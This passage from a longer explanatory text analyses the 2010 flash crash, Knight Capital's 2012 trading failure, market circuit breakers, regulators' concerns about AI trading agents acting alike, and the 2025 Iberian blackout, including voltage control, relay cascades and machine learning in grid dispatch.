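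There were then almost no buyers for some shares. Exchanges still listed *stub quotes*, offers at absurd prices that firms posted only to meet a requirement to quote a price. Shares in the consulting firm Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and recovered a minute later. Other shares traded for as much as $100,000. Even shares in some of the largest companies fell sharply, with Procter & Gamble down about 36% and 3M down about 18%, according to the SEC's early findings.

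More than 98% of the shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 changed hands within 10% of their 2:40 price, so the extreme prices affected a small part of the market. Still, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds, all at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. CME Group (2010), which owns the Chicago exchange, reported a few days later that no futures trades were cancelled. The Dow was down almost 1,000 points at its lowest and closed down 348.

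Cancelling trades protected people who had sold for a penny, but the prospect of cancellation drove buyers away. Suppose a firm buys a falling share and immediately sells an equivalent one elsewhere. If the exchange later cancels only the purchase, the firm has sold something it doesn't own and may lose heavily. Several firms told the investigators they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading. The exchanges also cancelled only trades more than 60% away from the normal price, which was harsh on anyone who had sold at half price.

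### The dispute over the cause

The official account attributes the crash to a large sale, executed in an unusually disruptive way, when the market was already short of buyers. CME Group objected that the sale's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume and less than 9% of the volume while the sale was running. The second figure is weak evidence, because the program's rule kept its share near 9% however much harm it did. The program's sales are better compared with purchases by long-term buyers, who meant to keep their contracts. In the 13 minutes before the pause, long-term sellers sold about 30,000 more contracts than these buyers bought, and the program alone had sold 35,000.

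In the 12 months before Waddell & Reed's sale, investors had made two other one-day sales at least as large. The joint report doesn't link either to a crash, so size alone doesn't show that the sale caused the 2010 crash. Waddell & Reed said that it had not intentionally disrupted the market.

To test whether high-frequency traders caused the crash, Kirilenko and colleagues used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, including which account was on each side. They measured, second by second, how each trader group's holdings changed as prices changed. While prices were falling on 6 May, high-frequency traders' holdings responded to price changes much as they had on the three days before, but the response changed for slower professional traders, whom they call market makers.

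This makes it unlikely that high-frequency traders set off the crash by suddenly changing their behavior, but it doesn't show that they were harmless. On ordinary days, they accounted for 34% of the trades that took the best available selling price, but for 58% of the last such trades before that price rose. They were often buying just before a price move, when a traditional market maker would have been selling. They could also absorb little of a large sale. The combined holdings of both groups stayed below 6,000 contracts on all four days, and the large sale was for 75,000. A fast trader that keeps to its usual limit passes an order that large on to other traders.

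The official joint report drew partly on an early version of this study's research, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it seems.

Menkveld (2017), summarizing work with Bart Yueshen, emphasizes the link between markets. Normally, firms that buy in one market and sell in another connect a large seller with buyers everywhere. If that link weakens, the seller meets only local buyers, who may be few. Under this explanation, looser coupling between the two markets made the crash worse because it cut the E-mini off from buyers elsewhere. In the official account, the fall reached the stock market through these same cross-market trades. Both accounts could be true at different times, since the link could have carried the selling into shares until 2:45 and then failed when it was most needed.

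American authorities named another suspect in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-minis from London, with *spoofing*, or placing orders one intends to cancel in order to mislead others about supply or demand. The following year, Sarao admitted the charges in a settlement and pleaded guilty in a related criminal case. According to the CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016), his program kept four to six very large sell orders at least three or four price steps away from the best offer, and moved them whenever the market moved. On 6 May, it changed these orders more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts from them traded. The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20% to 29% of all the sell orders in the book.

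Sarao had to pay more than $38 million. In 2020, a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention instead of jail, partly because he had helped authorities identify other market cheats, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing* (2020).

He admitted to less than the headlines suggest. The court order found that he contributed to an extreme imbalance between buy and sell orders, and that this imbalance helped cause the loss of buyers. He cancelled his orders at 2:40, about a minute before the steepest part of the fall.

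In *The Flash Crash*, a separate paper with the same main title, Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) examined the order book to the thousandth of a second and found the imbalance that Sarao's orders would have created. They then tested, on a range of days, whether imbalances that far from the current price predict later price changes, and found little or no relationship. They conclude that Sarao was very unlikely to have caused the crash and that the official account fits the data. They can't rule out that some trading program reacted to orders deep in the book and led others to withdraw, because nobody outside the firms knows what those programs did.

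The same researchers question whether the five-second pause ended the fall. In the minutes before the pause, reports of some SPY trades reached the public later and later. Once the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system began to label these trades as late, and prices recovered right afterward. Traders may have left because the data looked wrong and returned when they could see why. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the regulators' staff did not think data delays were the main factor. The two explanations are hard to separate because the pause and the first late labels were only moments apart, and the pause may have given the data time to catch up.

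On balance, the official account, that the crash came from a very fast sale into a market with few buyers, still fits best. A busy market alone was not enough to cause it. Aldrich and colleagues compared the crash with 9 August 2011, when the Chicago exchange handled more messages than on any previous day. Prices followed a similar path for most of the hour compared, but did not suddenly collapse. However, other fast electronic markets have had sudden swings since the 2010 crash. Prices of US government debt shot up and fell back in October 2014, and the British pound plunged in October 2016.

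### Knight Capital on 1 August 2012

No program is known to have malfunctioned in the flash crash, but Knight Capital's failure two years later began with an ordinary software mistake. Knight was a New Jersey brokerage firm involved in about 10% of all trading in American listed shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the failure in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the SEC's findings.

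Knight used a router that took each customer's order and sent smaller orders to the exchanges until the customer's order was complete. The router still contained code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally used a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

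In July 2012, Knight prepared the router for a new trading service at the New York Stock Exchange. The new code was supposed to replace Power Peg, and it reused the software switch that had once turned Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. Knight did not require a second person to check the work.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the same switch turned on Power Peg, which no longer had a check to stop it. It kept sending orders long after the other servers would have completed the customers' requests. From 212 small customer orders, Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or almost 19,000 trades for each order.

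Between about 8:01 am and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived.

One attempted repair also spread the fault from one server to all eight. Knight's engineers misjudged which server was faulty and, while the router was still trading, removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still had Power Peg on them, so new orders began to trigger it there too.

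The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block the router's orders. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares short, meaning it did not own them. At the average pace of those 45 minutes, the account would have passed its limit in less than a second. Senior staff saw the position growing soon after the market opened, but the monitoring screen didn't show the limits, raised no alarms, and fell behind when volume was high.

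### Why the market absorbed Knight's error

Knight lost more than $460 million, about 7% of the value of the shares it had bought and sold by mistake. The loss threatened the firm, which needed money from outside investors within days. The following July, its parent company merged with another trading firm, GETCO. The wider market continued to operate. The SEC order does not explain this contrast, but comparing its figures with those for the flash crash suggests several reasons.

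| | Large sale, 6 May 2010 | Knight's router, 1 August 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | Sold only | Bought $3.5 billion, sold $3.15 billion |
| Difference between buying and selling | $4.1 billion | About $0.35 billion |
| What it traded | One contract that represents the whole market | 154 separate stocks |
| Duration | About 20 minutes | About 45 minutes |

Knight's purchases and sales nearly balanced, so they put little pressure on the market as a whole. They were also spread across separate stocks, and a fall in one gave traders no strong reason to sell the others. By contrast, traders treat the E-mini as a measure of the entire market.

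Knight's program bought too high and sold too low, and every dollar it lost went to somebody else, so other traders had a reason to keep taking the opposite side. In the 2010 flash crash, by contrast, buyers had a reason to leave, because they could not tell whether a disaster they had not yet heard about was under way.

Knight's orders still hurt some investors outside the firm, who got worse prices than they otherwise would have, though others got better ones. In 37 stocks, Knight made more than half of all trades and the price moved by over 10%. The market held up that day partly by luck, because the damage could have spread much further if the router had bought without selling, or had traded the E-mini.

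### Buffers added since 2010

American regulators responded to the flash crash with several limits, some of which apply to the market and others to each broker.

| Buffer | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Single-stock pause (2010) | A stock moves 10% within five minutes | Stops trading in that stock everywhere in the US for five minutes |
| Price bands (2013, replacing the single-stock pause) | A trade would fall too far from the average price of the last five minutes, typically 5% for large companies | Prevents the trade, and pauses the stock for five minutes if its price stays stuck at the band |
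| Market-wide halt (revised in 2013) | The S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% below the previous day's close | Stops all share trading for 15 minutes at the first two levels, and for the day at the third |
| Pre-trade limits (2010) | An order exceeds the broker's preset financial limits or looks like an error | The broker's own system blocks it |

A pause triggered by a 10% move comes after some of the bad trades have happened. It can also miss a stock that drifts 10% over 45 minutes, as some did under Knight's orders. Price bands block trades outside a set range before they happen. A 5% band would have prevented anyone from selling Accenture for a cent, even if stub quotes remained.

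A market-wide halt existed in 2010, but prices did not fall far enough to trigger it. The 7% level would have triggered a halt, since the main indices were already down more than 4% when they dropped a further 5% to 6%. It is doubtful that 15 minutes would have been better than five seconds. A longer halt gives people time to check their data, but it also prevents anyone who needs to sell from doing so and stops the trades that keep related prices in line.

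That last problem appeared on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened sharply lower. The price bands triggered more than 1,200 pauses, most of them in funds that trade like shares. Firms that would normally have bought a cheap fund and sold its holdings couldn't do so while trading in either was paused. Some funds traded well below the value of their holdings. The bands prevented the one-cent trades of 2010, but the many separate pauses also hindered the trading that could have supported the funds' prices.

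In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the index fell 7% on four days, triggering the market-wide halt each time. It did not fall as far as 13% on any of those days. This is encouraging, though it is impossible to know how far prices would have fallen without the halts. The halts did not reverse the decline, and there was no reason to expect them to, because prices were falling in response to real bad news.

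A more basic objection is that a halt can speed up the selling it is meant to stop. Someone who plans to sell this afternoon may sell at once if the index nears the threshold, to avoid being locked in. If enough people do this, they push the index to the threshold. Economists call this the *magnet effect*, and it should be stronger when a halt is long and everyone can see it coming. The 2010 pause lasted only five seconds and was not widely expected.

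China's experience in January 2016 fits the objection well. Its new rules halted trading for 15 minutes when the main index fell by 5% and closed the market for the day at 7%. On 7 January, the index reached the first threshold soon after the market opened and the second within minutes of trading resuming. The authorities suspended the rules that night, after four trading days. Because the two thresholds were so close, anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry. But prices were already falling for other reasons, so the episode doesn't show how much of the fall the halts caused. It is stronger evidence against setting the thresholds so close together than against halts in general.

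Pre-trade limits avoid this problem because they stop one firm rather than everyone. The SEC rule requiring them was adopted in November 2010 and was already in force when Knight failed. Knight's compliance staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they met the rule. The staff listed the existing controls and checked that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

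The SEC (2013) found that a simple second check of the new code could have averted the failure. It also faulted Knight for not comparing the orders leaving the router with those entering it. Less than a year earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk mistakenly used test data in live trading. It fixed that system but did not check whether others could also send bad orders. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under the market access rule.

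The Knight case is therefore good evidence both that a working limit could have saved the firm and that a rule requiring limits doesn't guarantee they work. We can learn little from it about a crash like that of 2010, because the mutual fund company meant to sell 75,000 contracts, and a broker's check for errors would not necessarily have stopped the sale.

### AI traders that behave alike

The recent concern about AI in markets is mainly that many programs could react in the same way at the same time. Unlike accounts of the events of 2010 and 2012, these warnings are projections, and many have come from the Bank of England. In April 2025, the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which looks for risks to the whole financial system, published an assessment of AI. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the committee was considering the use of AI in trading and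 in banks' and insurers' main financial decisions, as well as firms' dependence on AI suppliers.

By 2026, the Bank of England was paying closer attention to AI *agents*, programs that act with little human direction. Members of Parliament had accused it of waiting to see what happened, which it denied. Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told them that the Bank was working with other countries to simulate how trading agents could worsen a crisis by "herding", or acting as a crowd (PYMNTS, *Bank of England Probes AI Threats to UK Financial Stability*). In June, she said that agents reacting in unison could amplify price swings and might require new rules (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*).

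In November, Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee, warned that AI trading agents could also collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, 2026). Later that month, the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information or interact across firms, according to Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026).

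The second crisis of 6 May 2010 is the closest observed parallel. Firms that had set their own limits, without AI and without consulting each other, withdrew from trading at about the same time. More similar limits would make such a withdrawal more abrupt. Suppose ten firms are willing to buy, and the first leaves when prices have fallen 1%, the second at 2%, and so on up to 10%. Five firms remain after a 5% fall, and four after a 6% fall. If all ten instead rely on the same AI model and leave at 5.5%, which is the same average, all ten remain after a 5% fall and none after a 6% fall.

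Similar traders can make a market steadier in small disturbances but much more fragile in larger ones. This fragility would be hard to notice on ordinary days, so it is worth testing for by simulation. The Bank of England was also considering a stress test of AI's effect on the financial sector, according to Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026).

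It is still uncertain how alike AI traders will be. Many products draw on a few foundation models, as Kolt and colleagues point out, but two firms can give the same model different data, goals and limits. More capable programs may also avoid some old mistakes. The program in 2010 kept selling into a collapse because its instructions ignored price, and a system that understood its task would probably have slowed down. But if many systems slowed down or stopped buying for the same good reason, the market could still run out of buyers.

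The Bank of England has explored "kill switches" that would cut off trading by AI systems, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). An automatic switch would have suited Knight's case, because only one firm was trading by mistake and the market could easily do without it. But if a sharp fall triggered the switches at dozens of firms at once, they would remove buyers just as the automatic pauses did in 2010.

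## Power grids and the Iberian blackout of 2025

Unlike a stock market, a power grid has a coordinator. A system operator, often working through a market, decides which power plants run and how much each produces, a task called *dispatch*. The operator normally seeks the cheapest combination that meets demand without overloading any line.

The *single-fault rule*, which engineers write as N-1, requires a grid of N components to keep working after the loss of any one of them. Red Eléctrica (2026), the company that runs Spain's transmission grid, describes the rule as a guarantee of supply against any one failure. On the morning of 28 April 2025, operators' calculations showed that Spain's grid met the rule, but shortly after noon it collapsed and caused Portugal's grid to collapse too.

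### What the single-fault rule costs

Suppose a city needs 900 MW. Two lines, each able to carry 500 MW, bring power from distant plants at $20 per megawatt-hour (MWh). A plant in the city charges $60.

| Plan | Imports | Local plant | Cost per hour | If one line fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheapest | 900 MW | 0 MW | $18,000 | The other line would have to carry 900 MW and overloads |
| Imports capped at the capacity of one line | 500 MW | 400 MW | $34,000 | The other line carries 500 MW, and nobody has to act |
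| Short overload allowed | 700 MW | 200 MW | $26,000 | The other line briefly carries 700 MW while the local plant adds 200 MW |

Under the cheapest plan, the surviving line overheats and disconnects, and the city loses power. Capping imports at 500 MW prevents this but raises the cost by 89%.

Operators can allow a short overload because a wire takes time to overheat. Doing so halves the extra cost, but the local plant has to respond quickly. If it doesn't, the second line disconnects too, leaving the city with 200 MW to meet a demand of 900 MW.

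The rule doesn't account for how likely a fault is. If a blackout would cost the city $18 million, the extra $8,000 an hour is worth paying only if a line fails at least once every 2,250 hours, or about every three months. That might be true in a stormy season but probably not in a calm one. Still, the chance of a rare fault is hard to estimate, and a blackout can spread far beyond the city where it starts.

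Published figures for the cost of the rule alone are hard to find, and the closest substitute is the cost of managing congested lines. Germany's Federal Network Agency put this at about 2.8 billion euros for 2024, or roughly 6 euros for each MWh the country consumed. Much of the money goes to paying plants on one side of a bottleneck to produce less and plants on the other side to produce more, as in the city. The figure overstates the cost of the rule because some lines would be overloaded even if nothing failed, but it also leaves out the cost of the spare lines that companies have built to satisfy the rule.

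### Voltage and reactive power

Spain's problem was voltage, whereas the city's was too much power on one wire. Voltage depends on a quantity called *reactive power*, which the power engineer Bialek (2026) explains for non-specialists in *The 2025 Iberian Blackout*. Coils and capacitors on an alternating-current grid repeatedly store energy and return it, so some energy flows back and forth without doing useful work. Reactive power measures this flow, in units called MVAr. By convention, capacitors produce reactive power and coils absorb it.

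Producing more reactive power raises the voltage nearby, and absorbing more lowers it. Reactive power is hard to transmit over long distances, so an operator has to correct a voltage problem close to where it occurs.

A transmission line both produces and absorbs reactive power. The amount it produces is nearly constant, but the amount it absorbs rises with the square of the current. Suppose a busy line produces 60 MVAr and absorbs 80, drawing the other 20 from the grid. If the current halves, the line absorbs only a quarter as much, or 20 MVAr, and supplies the remaining 40 to the grid. Lightly loaded lines therefore add reactive power to the grid, which raises the voltage.

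Power plants can counteract this by absorbing more reactive power when the voltage rises. Conventional plants have a regulator that makes them do so. Solar and wind plants can do the same through their inverters, the electronic devices that connect them to the grid. In Portugal these plants help to control voltage, but in Spain the rules had them operate at a *fixed power factor*, absorbing reactive power in proportion to their output, whatever the voltage was.

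Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate in *The Iberian Blackout* that a plant operating at a power factor of 0.98 absorbs about 0.2 MVAr for each megawatt it generates. If such plants reduce their output by 500 MW, they absorb about 100 MVAr less, and the voltage rises.

### The oscillations before the collapse

ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts from grid companies and regulators to investigate the blackout. Experts from two unaffected companies chaired it. The panel published its final report in March 2026 and deliberately did not assign liability.

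Wind and solar plants, many of them in the south-west, were producing about 70% of Spain's electricity that day. Starting at 12:03, voltage and power flows swung up and down about once every 1.6 seconds for almost five minutes. A slower oscillation, with a swing roughly every five seconds, began at 12:19 and lasted about three minutes. It was a type operators know well, in which generators in Iberia speed up and slow down against those in eastern Europe.

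In *Iberian blackout*, a set of lecture slides, Bialek attributes the first oscillation to malfunctioning controls at a single solar plant, which the official reports do not name.

The panel's findings support much of this. According to Albustami and Taha's summary, a converter caused the first oscillation. Solar plants feed the grid through converters. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a summary of the final report, describes the source as converter-driven instability in one area of southern Spain.

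Red Eléctrica's *Blackout in the Spanish Peninsular Electrical System the 28th of April 2025* (2025) contains the most detailed case for a fault in one plant's controls. The company identified a solar plant in Badajoz province generating about 250 MW. It checked nearby plants and found that only this one was oscillating. The oscillation stopped once the plant stabilised. Red Eléctrica thought an internal control fault was likely because network conditions at the connection point were acceptable, but it left the owner to clarify this.

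Red Eléctrica is an interested party, since Spain's competition and markets regulator is investigating it over the blackout. Inverters that work as designed can still interact badly with the grid, so instability does not prove a malfunction. One plant very probably started the first oscillation, but whether its controls were faulty is less certain. According to Red Eléctrica, the first oscillation may have set off the second.

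### How the remedy raised the voltage

Operators responded as their protocols required. They reconnected ten transmission lines and reduced exports, which damped the oscillations. They also disconnected some *shunt reactors*, large coils that absorb reactive power, because the oscillations had pulled the voltage down. All three measures tended to raise the voltage, the first two by reducing the current in each line.

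The choice of plants for the export cuts made this worse. Red Eléctrica reduced planned exports to France by 1,300 MW in two steps and those to Portugal by 545 MW. To lower generation, it accepted the cheapest offers in the country, which came mostly from solar plants in the south. Their power crosses many lines on its way to France, so reducing it left more of the grid lightly loaded. These plants also absorbed less reactive power as their output fell.

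When selecting power plants, the market treated Spain as a single point. It chose plants by price, without accounting for their location or their effect on voltage. This is a practical example of optimization neglecting factors that its objective leaves out.

By 12:32, the oscillations had subsided and the voltage on the main 400 kV network had settled below 420 kV, within Spain's upper limit of 435 kV.

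### Ninety seconds to a blackout

The times and amounts below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a briefing on the panel's findings, and from Bialek and Power Magazine.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Another 208 MW of smaller wind and solar units disconnected or cut their output, and net demand on local networks rose by about 317 MW |
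| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnected, removing 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnected, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnected, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnected |

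The voltage started to rise before any large component had failed. Red Eléctrica explains that renewable plants were reducing output to follow their schedules. At a fixed power factor, each plant that reduced its output also absorbed less reactive power. Inverters can change a plant's output within seconds, and power prices give owners a reason to do so. ENTSO-E compares the effect of some of these changes to that of switching equipment on or off.

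The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 MVAr, according to Albustami and Taha. Losing them removed more absorption than the 500 MW reduction had. As the voltage rose further, automatic protection disconnected other plants, and each disconnection removed more absorption and left the lines more lightly loaded. This protection is meant to prevent damage to a plant's equipment, but like the trading firms' automatic pauses in 2010, it did harm when many plants used it at once.

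This was a cascade in the strict sense, although the record of it is incomplete. The panel could not establish why most of the plants in the 928 MW group disconnected. According to a passage quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal’* (2026), the owners of some plants had no fault recordings to provide. The panel also had difficulty ordering events because not all the clocks were synchronized closely enough.

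The grid's automatic emergency response did little to help. When the frequency fell, systems in Spain and Portugal disconnected customers to bring demand back into line with generation. This is the right response to a power shortage, but here it raised the voltage, because those customers had also been absorbing reactive power. The investigators found that the grid would have collapsed even if the disconnections had been blocked.

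Digital Substation puts Spain's lost load at 25,638 MW. The Granada trip removed less than 1.5% of that amount. All of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, and full restoration took up to 16 hours in Spain and 12 in Portugal.

AI did not cause this blackout. The equipment involved was protective relays with preset thresholds, inverters running conventional control software, and reactors that people switched by hand.

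### Slack that nobody could use in time

The most obvious missing buffer was between the highest voltage Spain allowed on its main network and the voltage at which plants could disconnect. Spain allowed up to 435 kV, while the normal European range ends at 420 kV. Plants had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age, so the buffer was zero or 5 kV. A 420 kV limit would have left at least 15 kV.

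However, this does not explain the Granada trip. The voltage on the 400 kV network there was 417.9 kV at the time, which would have been acceptable anywhere in Europe. But the relay that disconnects a plant often measures the voltage on the plant's side of a transformer, where it can be much higher relative to its normal level. Suppose the transformer's setting adds 6% on that side. When the network is at 417.9 kV, or 4.5% above normal, the relay measures almost 11% above normal, and a relay set to 10% disconnects the plant.

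Shortly after 11:00 that morning, the voltage in some places rose by about 30 kV within five minutes. Two railway transformers in Zaragoza province disconnected, although the main network was within its limits. Red Eléctrica suggests that their owner had not adjusted them quickly enough, and describes the episode as a prelude to what may have happened elsewhere later.

Some relays were also set wrongly. The panel found that some plants disconnected at voltages they were required to withstand, and some disconnected instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. A stricter limit on the main network would have done little to keep a plant with either defect connected.

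The grid also had too few plants actively controlling voltage. Only ten conventional power stations were doing so, and few of them were in the south-west, where they would have helped most. The number was lower than usual because of a fire at one plant. After the oscillations, Red Eléctrica asked for another gas plant in Andalusia to start, but it needed an hour and a half and was due at 14:00.

Ten plants was also close to the number the system was designed to produce. Red Eléctrica sets a minimum amount of conventional generation for voltage control and adds plants if the market has not selected enough. When solar power is abundant, each extra gas plant costs money and adds nothing to the market's measure of success, so there is little reason to exceed the minimum.

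Spanish rules required the plants that were running to match their reactive power to a reference value at least 75% of the time, and several missed that target. ENTSO-E notes that the rules did not specify how quickly plants had to react and that plants faced no penalty for missing the target. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time how far the reactive power supplied fell short of what the grid needed.

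Spain also had plenty of shunt reactors. About 58% of their capacity was connected at 12:32, and the rest could have absorbed much more reactive power. But operators had to decide to connect each one and then do so manually, which the panel concluded was too slow for the last 38 seconds. In France, about half of the reactors can connect automatically when the voltage rises quickly, according to Bialek.

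Efficiency is only part of the explanation. Least-cost dispatch influenced which plants were running and which reduced their output, but much of the slack Spain needed already existed, in idle reactors and in inverters that could have controlled voltage if the rules had required it. Using it would have required new rules, settings and automatic switches more than new power plants. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) adds that Red Eléctrica had identified the problem with the inverter rules and was waiting for the regulator to approve a change.

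### Whether Spain met the single-fault rule

Digital Substation reports that the operators' calculations showed the grid was N-1 secure throughout the morning, meaning it could withstand the loss of any single component. Red Eléctrica argues that the events went far beyond what the N-1 rule covers. It counts at least nine wrongful disconnections of generation and describes the result as at least "N-9".

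That description gets the count right but is generous to the operator. Nine plants would be extremely unlikely to fail independently within half a minute. These plants were all exposed to the same rising voltage, and each one that disconnected raised it further for the rest. The single-fault rule protects well against independent faults, but offers little protection against a condition that can trip many plants at once. R2IM, the intersection design that allows for one rogue car at a time, has the same weakness.

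By 12:32, the grid probably could not have survived every possible single fault either. The rule is supposed to cover events like the loss of one transformer and 355 MW, yet the grid separated 24 seconds after that loss. Other things were changing during those seconds, so the loss of the transformer does not fully explain the separation. But a calculation showing that the grid met the rule earlier in the day does not prove that it still did at 12:32.

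Albustami and Taha explain how a standard check could miss the danger. The check removes one component at a time in a computer model and calculates the flows and voltages on the main network after the grid settles. It does not examine the voltage at each plant's relay, or whether the relay will act before then. In a state like Spain's at 12:32, every calculated voltage can be acceptable while several plants are about to disconnect.

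The official incident scale also failed to register the overvoltage behind the blackout, because it counts a voltage violation only after 30 seconds. The voltage in Spain was more than 10% above normal for 16 seconds, according to a section of the final report reproduced in the blog post *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026).

### No single cause

The panel found that no single cause explains the blackout, describing a "perfect storm of multiple factors" (quoted in Maturana and Blackburn, 2026). Oscillations, poor voltage control, rapid changes in output and wrongly set relays all contributed, and according to Power Magazine none of them would have brought down the system alone. The oscillation from the solar plant in Badajoz led operators to change the grid in ways that raised the voltage, but the grid was within its limits ten minutes later. It would probably have stayed up if the plants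 and reactors had controlled the voltage properly.

Although the blackout had many causes, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reserves of reactive power alone could have prevented the cascade. Red Eléctrica emphasises one of these simulations, in which conventional plants absorb more reactive power and the blackout does not happen. Much more *inertia*, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with Europe's. Voltage control therefore deserves more weight than the other factors.

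Who should have provided that control is still in dispute. Red Eléctrica's response to the final report carried a headline stating that the company had not failed. In April 2026, the Spanish regulator opened proceedings against Red Eléctrica and the large power companies, and the outcome was still unknown when Bialek's paper appeared in August.

Renewable energy does not deserve most of the blame it often gets for the blackout. Portugal also relied heavily on wind and solar power, but it required plants above 1 MW to help control voltage, and none of its generators disconnected until 12:33:18. Spain's problem was that it had replaced conventional plants faster than it had replaced the voltage control they provided. In October 2025, Red Eléctrica began authorising renewable plants to provide voltage control.

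### Why the rest of Europe kept its power

The collapse took 24 seconds to spread from Granada to the French border. It could in principle have gone further, because Spain and France share a synchronised grid that extends to Poland and Turkey. A small area of south-western France lost power very briefly, but ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) reports no significant disturbance elsewhere.

The power lines across the Pyrenees have relays that disconnect them when the grids on either side fall out of step. The relays disconnected the lines at 12:33:21, about two seconds after Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. Bialek credits this separation with keeping the disturbance from spreading there. Losing the connection did not harm Spain much, because a link between two grids that are out of step cannot deliver useful power.

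Portugal had no such protection from Spain, so the two grids stayed connected and collapsed together, even though Portugal had controlled its own voltage well. The Pyrenean relays worked because they responded to a loss of synchronism, whatever its cause. Automatically disconnecting customers did not help at all, because that measure was designed for a shortage of generation.

### How much fast reserve would be enough

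The panel recommends automatic reactors, voltage control by all generators where possible, and applying the European limit of 420 kV in Spain. These recommendations do not determine how much fast-acting reserve a grid should hold. *The Race between Protection and Control* (Albustami, Almassalkhi and Taha, 2026) calculates this by comparing each relay's delay before disconnecting a plant with how quickly the available devices can lower the voltage.

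In one simulation, on a standard test grid with 39 connection points, a large customer disconnects and the voltage at one plant jumps above its relay's threshold. If nobody acts, the relay disconnects the plant after 0.16 seconds and nine more plants follow. If plants absorb an additional 48 MVAr of reactive power, the voltage falls below the threshold in time and no plant disconnects. The researchers' earlier method could not protect the first plant, so it recommended only 17 MVAr, and all ten plants still disconnected.

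The relay's waiting time is a very effective buffer. On the same grid, relays that wait only 0.05 seconds act before most devices can respond, and even 300 MVAr from the fastest devices leaves one plant unprotected in at least one of the tested events. Waiting another 0.11 seconds reduces the reserve needed for full protection to 48 MVAr. Like the line's short overload in the city example, the extra wait gives other equipment time to act. But the wait must be limited because the relay is there to prevent damage to the plant.

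Across 108 simulated events on four grids, the recommended actions prevented every disconnection within two seconds, compared with 1,363 disconnections when nobody acted. These results assume that relays reset as soon as the voltage drops below their threshold. Some reset only when it falls 2% below the threshold, which can change the required reserve as much as the waiting time does. An operator would therefore need accurate relay settings for every plant, which the Spanish investigation found hard to obtain even after the blackout.

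The same applies to large electricity users. In July 2024, data centres drawing about 1,500 MW disconnected after a fault because their protection systems reacted to the voltage (Albustami et al.). When that much demand disconnects at once, the voltage rises for everyone still connected.

### Machine learning in dispatch

In grid control rooms, operators use machine learning mainly to forecast demand, wind and sunshine, and they feed the forecasts to conventional optimization programs. Large operators appear to have kept this arrangement through 2025 and 2026. With it, the single-fault check works as before, but a bad forecast can lead operators to check the wrong situation.

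Researchers also train neural networks to produce the dispatch itself, because an exact calculation for a large grid is slow. *CANOS* (Piloto, Liguori and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a network that produces a plan in 33 to 65 milliseconds, at a cost within 1% of the lowest possible. The network remains accurate when a component is missing from the grid.

That is useful, but it does not satisfy the single-fault rule, which requires one plan, chosen before the fault, that also works after it. In the city example, the cheapest plan is to import 900 MW with two lines and 500 MW with one. A network that gives both answers correctly has solved two separate problems, and the city still goes dark if it loses a line while importing 900 MW.

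Small errors matter here too. Suppose a network trained to follow the rule recommends importing 707 MW instead of 700. This plan costs $280 an hour (about 1%) less than the correct one, so it looks excellent judged by cost, but 707 MW is more than the surviving line can carry.

*Self-Supervised Learning for Large-Scale Preventive Security Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow* (Park and Van Hentenryck, 2023) includes possible failures in the training and adds a step that corrects the neural network's plan so that generation matches demand. This method is much closer to the rule, but it uses a simplified model of the grid that leaves out voltage and reactive power.

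Another approach is *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns to operate a simulated grid by trial and error. Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025), who developed the benchmark *RL2Grid* with grid operators, found that existing methods struggle with a grid's hard physical limits. Such a program can learn to avoid overloads in most of its practice runs, but the single-fault rule must hold for every component on the list.

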